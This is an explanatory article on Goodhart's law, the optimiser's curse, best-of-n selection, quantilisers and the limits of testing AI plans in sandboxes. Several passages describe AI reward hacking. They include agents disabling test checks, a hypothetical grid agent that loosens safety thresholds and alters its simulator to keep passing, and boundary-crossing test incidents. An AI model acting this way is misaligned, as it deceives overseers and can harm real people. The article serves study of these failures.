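# Goodhart-style proxy failure and the limits of testing AI plans in a sandbox

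## Proxies, plans and sandboxes

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people use it as a target. The name comes from monetary policy, and people now apply the idea to school tests, hospital targets and citation counts. In artificial intelligence, it describes a common failure in which a program searches for the highest-scoring behaviour and finds one that nobody wanted. Developers often test such behaviour first in a simulation or on an isolated computer, which catches many failures but misses others.

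Suppose a firm needs software for a fleet of delivery robots. The firm and its customers want parcels to reach the right people, intact, without a robot knocking anyone over. This is the *true goal*, written V. Nobody can compute V at the end of a working day, because it depends on things like whether a parcel left on a step was still there at six o'clock. So the firm counts the parcels that its scanners mark as delivered. This count is the *proxy*, written U, a measurable score that stands in for the true goal.

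A *plan* is a sequence of actions, or a rule for choosing actions, that someone can score before or while a machine carries it out. Here it is a complete routine for loading, driving and handing over. The firm writes a program that generates thousands of routines and keeps the best one. An *optimiser* is any process that searches among plans for a high score, such as biological evolution, a route planner, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or an AI agent. Nobody would test thousands of untried routines on real streets, so the firm runs them in a simulated town. The town is a *sandbox*, or box, which is a simulated or sealed environment where plans run so that their effects stay inside.

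The firm therefore chooses the plan *p* with the highest U(*p*, sandbox), while what matters is V(*p*, world). Two substitutions hide in that step. Suppose the winning routine marks 200 parcels a day in the simulated town. On real streets it marks only 180, because real lifts are slow, and 150 of those reach the right person. Then:

U(*p*, sandbox) − V(*p*, world) = [U(*p*, sandbox) − U(*p*, world)] + [U(*p*, world) − V(*p*, world)] = 20 + 30

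The sandbox accounts for 20 parcels of the shortfall and the score for the other 30. If every routine fell short by the same 50 parcels, the top scorer would still be the best routine. The choice is affected when the shortfall differs between routines enough to change their ranking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly defines a misspecified reward as one that fails to preserve the order of preference among outcomes.

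A *loophole* is a plan that scores high in a way the designers did not intend, such as scanning every parcel at the depot and going home. *Reward hacking* is the usual name for earning the score in a training run or test without doing the intended task.

### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark in 1975, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. He said that a pattern observed in statistics tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was commenting on monetary targets, which central banks had begun to use a few years earlier. Each country tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had moved most steadily with national income. These relationships then broke down, and in most countries the breakdown was worst for the measure the bank had picked. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person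 account reposted on a central-banking blog, describes the remark as a humorous throwaway, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

Later work made Goodhart's law more precise. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a December 2017 post, Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed that the law covers at least four mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) then gave simple models of them in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They define a *Goodhart effect* as a collapse of the statistical link between goal and proxy that optimisation causes. A partial weakening of the link should count too.

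In the *regressional* kind, the proxy equals the true goal plus noise. A routine that happened to meet light traffic on its simulated day scores higher than it deserves, so picking the top scorer means picking partly for luck. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is also the least harmful kind, because the top scorer is usually still the best choice on the available evidence.

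The *extremal* kind appears when search goes beyond the range in which anyone has observed the link between proxy and goal. Among ordinary routines, more parcels marked means more parcels delivered, but the highest counts come from routines that fling parcels at doors from a moving robot. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives an abstract version. Draw points at random from a distribution in which U and V are correlated, but allow only points inside a circle around the average, and keep the point with the highest U. At first, drawing more points raises both the U and the V of the point you keep. With enough draws, that point sits at the edge of the circle, where U is as large as it can be and V has fallen back to its average. The correlation among ordinary points hasn't changed, but it no longer matters because the limits of what is possible now determine which point has the highest U.

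*Causal* Goodhart occurs only when something intervenes on the proxy. Human couriers scan a parcel when they hand it over, so scans normally track deliveries. If a routine produces the scans directly at the depot, they no longer do. Selecting existing days with many scans doesn't cause this failure, because it doesn't create any scans.

In the *adversarial* kind, someone with a different goal manipulates the proxy. For example, a shop that earns a bonus for each marked parcel splits every order into five. The adversary can also arise within the search for plans. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that a large and rich enough space of plans is bound to contain some that amount to adversarial strategies, such as one that delivers parcels properly on simulated streets but dumps them on real ones.

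Demski and Garrabrant add that the four types tend to appear as optimisation increases, roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. If that is right, a trial with a weak optimiser is poor evidence about a strong one. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises the technical literature as agreeing that the gap between proxy and goal widens with optimisation pressure and is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimiser intends.

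*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the classification's "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use and that regressional effects do not seem to be what the original law was about. In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz presents a rival scheme and credits the ideas to a collaborator named Justin. It sorts failures by whether the person choosing was wrong about which things influence which, by what rule they do so, or how chance is distributed. The original four labels also overlap. For example, scanning at the depot is a causal failure, but it is also an extreme plan unlike anything a courier does. Demski and Garrabrant similarly leave open whether a machine taking control of its own reward signal is an extremal failure, a causal one or a fifth kind. The labels are more useful for asking how the link between a proxy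 and its goal broke than for sorting cases into categories.

Optimising a proxy can still serve the goal, despite Goodhart's law. *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, describes formal work that separates cases where it does from cases where it does harm.

### Two ways out of the box

Suppose the simulated town has no flower beds and no toddlers. A routine that cuts across front gardens scores well and does no damage in the simulation, but does a lot of damage the first time it runs in a real town. The missing toddlers are a *coverage gap*, which is anything that matters to the true goal but that the sandbox leaves out or the score does not count. In such a case the sandbox contains the plan perfectly during testing, and the plan fails only when someone carries it out in the real world.

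*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains why strong search finds these gaps. When a proxy omits something relevant to the goal, optimisation will trade away any amount of it for any gain in score, however small. The firm's count leaves out flower beds, so a plan that adds one parcel scores higher no matter how many flower beds it destroys.

A *boundary crossing* is an action taken during a test that affects systems outside the sandbox. Suppose the computer running the simulated town is also connected to the firm's live parcel database. A routine that writes "delivered" into that database raises its count, and real customers get messages about parcels they never received. This harm happens before anyone has decided to use the plan. Two incidents in 2026 were boundary crossings: an OpenAI security test that spread to the company Hugging Face, and tests of Anthropic's Claude models in which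 the instructions described the internet as simulated.

Demski and Garrabrant contrast a video-game player, who sees the game only through a screen and acts on it only through a controller, with an agent that is part of the world it acts on. A sandbox is meant to put the optimiser in the player's position. But the simulation runs on a real machine, with memory, cables and an operator who reads the results, so engineers have to build the separation, and the test can leak if they get it wrong.

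The repairs for the two failures conflict. A firm closes coverage gaps by making the town more realistic, with live maps, real traffic feeds and more tools, but each connection is a possible way out of the sandbox. The US standards agency NIST makes the related point that, in tests, the ability to run code gives an AI agent many new opportunities to solve a task in ways the evaluator did not intend.

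Many loopholes, however, have no effect outside the sandbox. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, sorts the cheating in its own test logs into two categories. In solution contamination, a model obtains information that improperly reveals the answer, such as a walkthrough on the internet. In grader gaming, it exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring, for example by disabling the checks in a coding task. A model that disables a check in its own test code changes nothing outside the sandbox, and reading a walkthrough brings information in but usually changes nothing elsewhere.

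A single plan can both exploit a coverage gap and interfere with the test. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of a power grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. The outage count doesn't measure the danger this creates. The simulation tests might have revealed it, but the agent modifies the simulator so that the code still passes.

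### Three kinds of restriction

The natural response to these problems is to restrict the optimiser. Restriction can mean several things, and arguments about whether it works often fail to distinguish them.

A *limit on means* removes tools, time, access or options. The firm unplugs the test computer from the network, or bars its robots from main roads. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, classifies the isolation of AI tests along three axes of this sort: the tools a model may use, the protection of the host computer, and the model's network access to outside systems. Such a limit makes plans impossible only as far as the barrier holds, and a plan that gets round the barrier keeps its full score.

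A *limit in the objective* is a restriction built into the optimiser's score, so breaking it lowers the score. The firm deducts fifty points for every garden crossed. Crossing a garden is still possible, but it no longer improves the total score, provided the penalty term detects the crossing.

A *limit on search* restricts how hard the optimiser looks. The firm could stop after a hundred routines, or draw from routines that human couriers already use. Demski and Garrabrant explain the best-known formal version, the quantiliser. It starts with a trusted distribution of plans, in which the proxy overstates the true goal by at most *c* on average. It discards all but the top-scoring fraction *f* and picks at random from the rest. The expected overstatement is then at most *c*/*f*, because in the worst case all the error is in the plans that remain. If couriers' routines overstate deliveries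 by two parcels on average, picking from the top tenth risks an expected error of at most 20 parcels, and picking from the top hundredth risks up to 200. The guarantee depends on whether the starting distribution deserves that trust. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* notes that choosing at random also makes the system less useful.

The evidence about limits on search comes from theorems. Discussion of limits in the objective relies heavily on thought experiments, while the evidence about limits on means comes from laboratory tests and real incidents.

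### The claim that restriction can backfire

The claim that restricting an optimiser can make it more likely to use loopholes outside the sandbox sounds paradoxical, because restriction is the standard remedy. A robot with fewer tools and less access should have fewer ways to do harm, and some theory supports this. Marklund and colleagues give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, outcome-based objective produces catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. They also prove what they call Goldilocks' law. If an agent is rewarded for its proxy score but loses reward for straying from a set of harmless default policies, then some combination of proxy and optimisation pressure gives a better outcome than the default. The proxy can carry very little information about the true goal. The theorem does not help a designer find such a combination. It also restricts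 the agent by limiting its search, so it leaves open what happens when a firm takes away a tool or adds a penalty.

The contrary idea arose from discussions of penalties. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital's online reference work on AI alignment, considers a designer who adds a penalty to rule out a bad plan X. The next-best plan may be the one most similar to X that avoids the penalty. For example, the robot that loses points for gardens takes the playground instead. *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes the same tendency for restrictions and patches in general. Neither argument establishes the stronger claim, since a plan similar to the forbidden one might stay entirely inside the sandbox.

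A numerical example shows that the stronger claim is at least coherent. Suppose the firm's optimiser has two plans. Honest doorstep delivery marks 180 parcels as delivered. Breaking into the live database is slow and marks 150, none of which arrive. With no restrictions, the optimiser picks honest delivery. If the firm bars the robots from main roads, honest delivery falls to 120 and the optimiser picks the break-in. If the firm also cuts the network connection, the optimiser picks honest delivery again. Both measures limit the means available, so neither can raise the best possible score, but each can change which plan achieves it.

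"More likely" here refers to the rate of loophole use per attempt, not the share of successes that come through loopholes. Suppose that in a thousand unrestricted attempts an agent succeeds honestly 900 times and through an outside loophole 20 times, and that in a thousand restricted attempts the figures are 50 and 15, with the remaining attempts failing. Loopholes rise from about 2% of successes to 23%, even though the agent uses them less often. A fair test of the claim compares the same optimiser on the same task with and without the restriction, and counts failures as well as successes.

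## Choosing the highest-scoring of many plans

The simplest optimiser scores a list of plans, with some error in each score, and carries out the highest-scoring plan. It doesn't learn and has no hostile intent, so any failure comes from selection alone. The arithmetic is the same whether the error comes from a faulty simulator or from a score that leaves something out.

### The optimiser's curse

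Suppose three plans are each worth zero, and a planner's estimate of each is off by a random amount from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, since it is as likely to be too high as too low. But the highest of the three averages 0.85, so a planner who picks that plan and trusts its estimate will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average. This is the optimiser's curse mentioned earlier, which the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named in 2006. It generalises the winner's curse of auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. The average overestimate grows with the number of plans. It is about twice the standard deviation of the error for 30 equally good plans, and more than three times for 1,000.

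A planner can pick the best plan and still be disappointed by its result. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”*, tabulate how often the planner picks the best of three plans and the average disappointment, when the plans' true values lie a distance Δ apart. When Δ is 1, the planner picks the best plan 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. (The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error.) When Δ is 3, the figures are 98% and 0.07. Disappointment is largest when Δ is zero, even though all three plans are then equally good. In all these cases, the planner should still pick the top-scoring plan and only needs to expect less of it than its score suggests.

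This holds because the three estimates are equally reliable. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example in which reliability varies. A planner estimates the values of ten actions, with normal, unbiased errors. Five of the actions are truly worth 10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are truly worth −20 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of 100.

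The planner picks a bad action about 90% of the time. The largest of five standard normal draws averages 1.16, so the best-looking good action scores about 10 + 2 × 1.16 = 12.3. A bad action scores higher than that if its error exceeds 32.3, or 0.323 standard deviations, which happens 37% of the time. The probability that all five bad actions fall short is therefore 0.627⁵, or just under 10%.

The winning action scores about 99 on average but is really worth about −17, which is worse than the −5 expected from picking one of the ten at random. With only one action of each kind, the planner picks the bad one 38% of the time and averages −1.5, which is better than chance. With fifty of each, it picks a bad one almost every time and does worse than chance.

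### Goodhart's curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), coined the term *Goodhart's curse* for the combination of the optimiser's curse with Goodhart's law. The optimiser's curse concerns mistakes in estimating a quantity, while Goodhart's curse also covers mistakes in choosing which quantity to estimate. A strong search for a high proxy score U tends to end up where U most exceeds the true value V, even though the search does not target that gap.

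More information can correct an AI's mistaken estimates, but not a mistake in the definition of its target. An example on Arbital describes an AI whose formal target defines human values through some property of human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats human protests as evidence about its target and acts cautiously. Later it learns exactly what brains are like, and the target as written turns out to favour giving everyone heroin. Because its estimates are now accurate, protests give it no new information about the target. It is no longer uncertain enough to be cautious, even though the definition is still wrong.

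Arbital acknowledges that nobody had yet written out convincing conditions for when the curse applies. It also credits Scott Garrabrant with a case where strong selection on a proxy works well.

### When harder search still helps

Let a plan's score be U = V + X, where V is its true value and X is an independent error, and let both be standard normal. Someone reports that a plan scored *u*. How much of that is true value? V and X have identical distributions and enter the sum in the same way, so on average each must account for the same share. The two shares add up to *u*, and therefore:

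E[V | U = *u*] = *u*/2

Every extra point of score adds half a point of expected true value, however high the score already is. If the error varies more than the goal, the fraction is smaller than a half, but it never reaches zero. The planner's disappointment also grows with *u*, so the optimiser's curse is fully present, but searching more plans still raises the winner's expected true value. The gains slow down as the search grows, and going from 100 plans to 1,000 adds only about half a point.

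### Heavy tails

This result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Under the normal model, a score of 10 could come from V = 5 and X = 5, or from V = 0 and X = 10. The even split is about 70 billion times as likely, because a normal distribution makes one very extreme value far rarer than two moderately extreme ones together. If the error's probability density instead falls off as 1/*x*⁴, the single large error is about 17,000 times as likely as the even split, so a plan that scores 10 is almost certainly an ordinary plan with a huge error.

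A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*, and light-tailed otherwise. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two results for plans whose error X and true value V are independent. If X is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger technical sense) and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value of the plans scoring above a threshold returns to the average of all plans as the threshold rises. If X's tail is lighter than any exponential and V has no upper limit, that expected value instead rises without bound. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) find an intermediate case for goals that have a maximum, where the benefit of selection levels off if the error's tail falls off exactly exponentially.

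As a search considers more plans, the true value of the plan it chooses can first rise and then fall. This happens in the normal model above if one plan in 1,000 contains a loophole that overwrites its score with the maximum, whatever the plan is really worth. With enough plans, these rare large errors determine which plan is chosen, as they would with a heavy-tailed error distribution, although the tail here is not technically heavy because the score has a ceiling.

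| Plans searched | Average top score without loopholes | True value of winner without loopholes | True value of winner with loopholes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

When some plans exploit loopholes, the best number of plans to compare is between 100 and 200. A set of 10,000 almost certainly includes a plan that exploits a loophole, so the highest-scoring plan is no better than a random one.

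Heavy tails can also defeat a common safeguard. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from a second model that predicts human ratings. They subtract a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the trained model's output probabilities differ from those of the original model. The penalty in effect limits search.

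Kwa and colleagues show how a model could earn a high reward at almost no penalty. It behaves as before, except that a fraction 1/*t* of the time it produces an output with reward *t*. This raises its average reward by about 1, however large *t* is. The penalty is based on the model's divergence from the original. If the original model exceeded reward *t* with probability 1/*t*³, the divergence is roughly (1/*t*) × ln(*t*²), which shrinks as the output becomes more extreme, from 0.014 when *t* is 1,000 to 0.00003 when *t* is a million. With normally distributed rewards, the penalty is about *t*/2, so it grows with *t*.

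To test whether real reward models have heavy-tailed scores, Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous sample of random text. They also searched specifically for extreme inputs and found none extreme enough to exploit in this way, although no such search can cover every possible input.

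### When the error depends on the goal

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found in 2023 that optimising a language model against a small reward model eventually made it worse by the standard the reward model was meant to capture. Searching harder should never do such harm if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in these reward models depend on the goal.

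The post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* notes that with independent errors, selecting for a high score can never do worse on average than picking at random. In Arbital's example of ten actions, selection did much worse than random, even though every error was normally distributed, because the bad actions had the large errors. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if errors are normal but their spread depends on a plan's true value, unlimited search ends at whichever true value has the widest spread of errors. When that value is below average, the search does worse than chance. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) likewise finds that normally distributed scores can produce reward hacking when the scores of wrong answers vary a lot.

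An evaluator's errors can average zero at every level of true value and still make selection useless. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value, V, has a standard normal distribution. The evaluator makes normally distributed errors on plans with V between −1 and 1 and scores all others perfectly. Very high scores then come almost entirely from the middling plans, because only they can have large errors, and the expected true value of the winners falls back to zero.

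Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, name three possible outcomes. In the *benign* case, the score stops distinguishing better from worse among the top scorers, but the goal still approaches its maximum. In the *weak* case, the expected goal stays below some level short of the maximum. In the *strong* case, it falls to its minimum.

When goal and error are jointly normal, dependence changes the size of the benefit. Let *a* be the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance. For a high threshold *m*, the plans that score above it have an expected true value of about

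*m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

With *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, this gives the slope of one half found earlier. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which keeps the slope positive. Without that assumption it can be negative. For example, *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5 give a slope of −1/4, so each extra point of score lowers the expected true value by a quarter of a point. But this proxy is negatively correlated with the goal from the start, so even a small trial could reveal the problem. Under joint normality the slope is constant, so if choosing higher-scoring plans raises the expected true value at first, it continues to do so.

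The second case has no such warning. The goal has an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, the error is heavy-tailed, and large errors occur mainly where the goal is small. Strong search drives the expected goal to 0, whereas with an independent error with the same tail it would return to 1. Surprisingly, the expected goal falls faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter. At a threshold of 10, the formula gives an expected goal of about 0.01 for one error distribution and 0.0001 for a lighter-tailed one. Knowing how heavy the tail is therefore isn't enough to predict how much harm a search will do.

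### Best-of-n selection

Developers run this kind of search when they use *best-of-n selection*, in which a language model writes N answers and the developers return the one that a reward model scores highest. Increasing N strengthens the search without retraining any model. At N = 64, about half of the selected answers come from the top 1% of the score distribution. A reward model can rank ordinary answers well and still fail on answers in that top 1%.

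*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four ways quality can change as N grows: it can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline from the first extra answer. Gui and colleagues examined which of these occur in practice, using 65 combinations of a task and a learned reward model, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of them, the top-scoring eighth of answers was at least as good as the average answer. The six exceptions all came from one programming benchmark. With one reward model on that benchmark, correctness peaked at N = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at N = 32. With three others, correctness fell from the first extra answer, by 17 points in the worst case.

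Failures in this sample were rare but severe. The same problem arises when robots choose among candidate actions. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that turn images and instructions into movements, found that as the number of candidates (N) grew, selection increasingly favoured those whose predicted scores were too high.

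### Correcting the scores

One remedy is to consider as many plans as before but discount high scores more when they are less reliable. Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction that does this. The planner starts with a prior belief about how good plans tend to be and moves each estimate towards it, moving noisier estimates further. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, describes a similar correction that its author published with colleagues a year after Smith and Winkler.

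In Arbital's example, the ten actions have an average value of −5 and a standard deviation of 15. Suppose the planner knows this, treats the true values as roughly normal, and knows how noisy each estimate is. It gives an estimate with error 2 a weight of 225/(225 + 4), or 98%, and an estimate with error 100 a weight of 225/(225 + 10,000), or 2.2%. The rest of the weight goes to the average of −5. A bad action that scores 99 now drops to about −2.7, while a good action that scores 12.3 stays at about 12. The planner will practically always choose well, because a bad action would need a score near 770 to win, and that is almost eight standard deviations of the estimate's error above its true value.

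But the correction relies on the planner's estimates of the noise. If the planner wrongly assigns one of the bad actions an error of 2, that action keeps nearly its whole score and will often win. Arbital makes the more general objection that a search over a very wide space will find the places where the prior or the variance estimates are wrong. The correction is most useful when somebody can check the noise independently, for example by scoring the same plan several times, although repeated scoring cannot reveal an omission that affects every score equally.

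*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a related idea, pessimism, to best-of-N selection. Its rationale is that sampling many answers turns up unusual ones, which the reward model's training did little to prepare it to score.

### Stopping early

Another remedy is to search less. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) derive a rule for when to stop. They first measured how often the problem arises by training programs on proxy rewards in small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, and tracking a separate true reward. In 19.3% of experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation became stronger.

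The explanation is geometric. A plan can be represented by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible plans then form a many-sided solid, and each reward function corresponds to a direction within it. Training first moves straight in the proxy's direction, which raises both the proxy and the true reward if the angle θ between their directions is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the path reaches a face of the solid, where the frequency of some action is zero and can't fall further, so it has to turn and follow that face. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

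Each turn also reduces the proxy reward gained by a step of the same length. Karwowski and colleagues prove that training should stop once the gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the steepest possible gain. This threshold is half the steepest possible gain if θ is 30 degrees, and 17% of it if θ is 10 degrees. Training past the threshold would reduce the reward under at least one possible true goal within the angle θ of the proxy.

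The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. This loss occurs because the rule guards against the worst possible goal, and the actual goal is usually more favourable. The rule also needs an upper bound on the angle θ. If the true angle exceeds that bound, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. A designer could estimate the angle by having experts judge a sample of behaviour directly, provided they can recognise the true goal when they see it.

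### Quantilisers

A quantiliser picks at random from the top-scoring fraction *q* of a trusted base distribution of plans. MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the method, which MIRI presents in *New paper: “Quantilizers”* (2015).

The bound on overstated scores also applies to harm. Keeping only a fraction *q* of the distribution multiplies the probability of each surviving plan by at most 1/*q*, so the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution.

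Suppose people produce a disastrous plan once in a million attempts, and the disaster does 10 million units of harm. Ordinary planning then has an expected harm of 10 units per plan. With *q* = 1%, the quantiliser picks the disastrous plan at most once in 10,000 attempts, so its expected harm is at most 1,000 units. If the disastrous plan has the highest score, an unrestricted maximiser picks it every time, so its expected harm is 10 million units.

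Best-of-n selection has a similar limit. It can only choose a plan that is among the n draws, so best-of-100 picks any given plan at most 100 times as often as a single draw would. A quantiliser with the same limit gets a slightly higher average score. If scores are normally distributed, a random pick from the top 1% averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for the best of 100. Taylor proved that no rule with this limit gets a higher average score than the quantiliser.

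The guarantee depends on three things. First, the base distribution has to be good enough. If ordinary plans end in disaster once in 1,000 attempts, a 1% quantiliser's plans could do so once in ten. Limiting the means a plan may use can weaken the guarantee further, because it removes plans from the base distribution. If a designer removes nine-tenths of the harmless plans and none of the disastrous ones, the disastrous ones become up to ten times as common before selection starts.

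Secondly, there must be a limit to how much the score can understate a plan's true value. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that without this limit the quantiliser has no guarantee, and only imitating the base distribution has one. A few plans with enormous benefits that the score misses could make the base distribution look harmless on average, and selection might discard those plans and keep the harmful ones.

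Third, the factor of 1/*q* applies to a single choice. A planner that quantilises three successive steps at 1% each can make a sequence up to a million times as likely as before. Ranking whole plans once avoids this, but the planner then cannot choose again after each step. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers do poorly in repeated games.

Carey also tested quantilisers on three tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a simulated robot hop, and playing video pinball. In each, a program trained to maximise the proxy scored well on it but badly on the true goal, where the quantilisers did better. The strictest quantiliser also clearly beat plain imitation of human players at hopping, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied. The programs had learned from a limited sample of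 human play and only approximated a true quantiliser, which may explain the weaker results.

A softer version of best-of-n selection is more likely to choose high-scoring candidates but doesn't always take the top one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* tested this method at several strengths on 60 robot tasks with 75 candidates each. The method helped modestly, and no single setting was best for both safety and success under every kind of error.

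### Locating the breaking point

All these limits would be easier to set if designers knew where harder search starts to do harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that they cannot know this in advance. Whether strong optimisation helps depends on the tail of the error between the proxy and the true goal. Nobody can calculate that tail, because the true goal cannot be written down as a formula. The paper concludes that developers of general-purpose AI should commit to a limit beforehand, either by stopping optimisation with a safety margin or by restricting the model's capacity.

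The loophole model shows how hard it is to find the point by experiment. Suppose one plan in a million overwrites its score. A search through 1,000 plans will include such a plan about once in every 1,000 trials, so almost every trial will miss the loophole. A search through ten million plans will almost certainly find it. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that a test with a finite pool of answers cannot certify a search larger than that pool.

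The argument is weaker when people can check the true goal case by case. They don't need a formula for V if they can run each program and see whether it works. Gui and colleagues used half of their checked answers to choose a cap on N and the other half to test it. In the six combinations where top-scoring answers were worse than average, the cap improved correctness by about nine percentage points over always using 32 answers. Within the range they tested, they could locate the breaking point well enough to set a useful cap.

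*Take Goodhart Seriously* treats the strong form of Goodhart's law as the plausible default for general-purpose systems. In measurements so far, proxies failed in a minority of cases, but these tests used small artificial worlds and short lists of answers, so they provide little evidence about much stronger search. The paper also leaves open how large the safety margin should be. Early stopping has the same difficulty, since its rule requires a bound on the angle between proxy and goal. Using a quantiliser requires an estimate of how much harm ordinary plans do, rather than how far proxy and goal diverge among the highest-scoring plans. People can often estimate that harm from experience, unless it is so rare that it has never happened.

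## Robots and digital organisms selected in simulated tests

A robot's controller is the program that turns its sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers often develop one in a simulator, because simulated robots are cheap, run faster than real time and can fall without damage. An optimiser tries thousands of versions, and the engineers copy the highest-scoring one onto the real machine. The score can measure exactly what the engineers want, such as how long a pole stays upright, but the controller can still fail on the real machine because the simulator's masses, friction and delays differ slightly from the real ones.

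### Simulation optimisation bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a tuned controller tends to disappoint. Let *J*(θ, ξ) be the total reward that a controller with settings θ earns in a world with physical properties ξ. Nobody knows the real ξ exactly, so the engineers draw *n* simulated worlds from a plausible range and pick the settings with the highest average reward across them, Ĵₙ(θ). The *simulation optimisation bias* is:

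E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max E[*J*(θ, ξ)] ≥ 0

The first term is the winner's average reward in simulation, the figure the engineers see. The second is the best average any one controller could achieve over the whole range of worlds. The first is at least as large because the optimiser can fit the settings to the worlds it was given. The chosen controller's real average reward cannot exceed the second term, so on average its simulated reward overstates its real reward by at least the bias.

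Muratore and his co-authors illustrate this with a passenger in a catapult on either Mars or Venus. The passenger can adjust only the spring and wants to fly as low as possible. In a simplified version, a spring setting of θ gives a height in metres of θ² on Mars and (θ − 2)² on Venus, and the planets are equally likely. The best setting is 1, which gives a height of 1 metre on either planet. A passenger who practises in only one simulated world, say Mars, chooses 0 and expects to stay on the ground. The real height averages 2 metres, because the passenger reaches 0 metres on Mars and 4 on Venus.

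With *n* randomly drawn practice worlds, the simulated height averages 1 − 1/*n* and the real height 1 + 1/*n*. For ten worlds, the averages are 0.9 and 1.1 metres. The overstatement shrinks as the passenger practises in more worlds. This is the optimiser's curse again, with faulty simulators in place of noisy estimates. Adding worlds doesn't help with an error they all share, such as a missing source of friction.

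### Why long plans make it worse

Small errors grow during a simulation because each prediction starts from the previous predicted position. If each step can multiply an existing error by a factor *L*, the error grows roughly as *L*ᴴ over *H* steps, according to the usual estimate, given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If *L* is 1.2 and every step also adds a new error of 1 millimetre, the total can reach 7 millimetres after five steps and 19 centimetres after twenty.

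Compounding errors can make a long prediction too high or too low, and optimisation then favours plans whose errors raise their scores. If a simulator randomly adds or subtracts one point at each step, the errors over 100 steps mostly cancel, typically leaving a total error of about 10 points in either direction. But if one manoeuvre always earns an undeserved point, a plan can repeat it 100 times and gain 100 points.

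Simulated creatures have evolved to exploit errors in their simulators. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who breed programs and virtual creatures by mutation and selection. In one, Karl Sims evolved swimmers in a simulator that calculated motion in short time steps, which was accurate enough for ordinary movement but accumulated errors when something moved fast. Swimmers evolved that rapidly twitched small body parts, and the errors gave them free energy and unrealistic speed. In a later simulator, soft-bodied creatures evolved to have only a few cells because the program used longer time steps for small bodies. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, the program pushed them back out, and the creatures travelled by vibrating.

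*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives how large this effect can get. It calls a simulator exploitable if there are two policies (rules for choosing actions) that it ranks in the opposite order from reality. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 point, later rewards count for less so that the total cannot exceed *H*, and the simulator misplaces at most a fraction δ of the probability of what happens next. The simulator can then prefer the worse policy by a margin of up to ε points, while the other policy is really better by the same margin, where:

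ε = *H*(*H* − 1) / (*H* − 1 + 1/δ)

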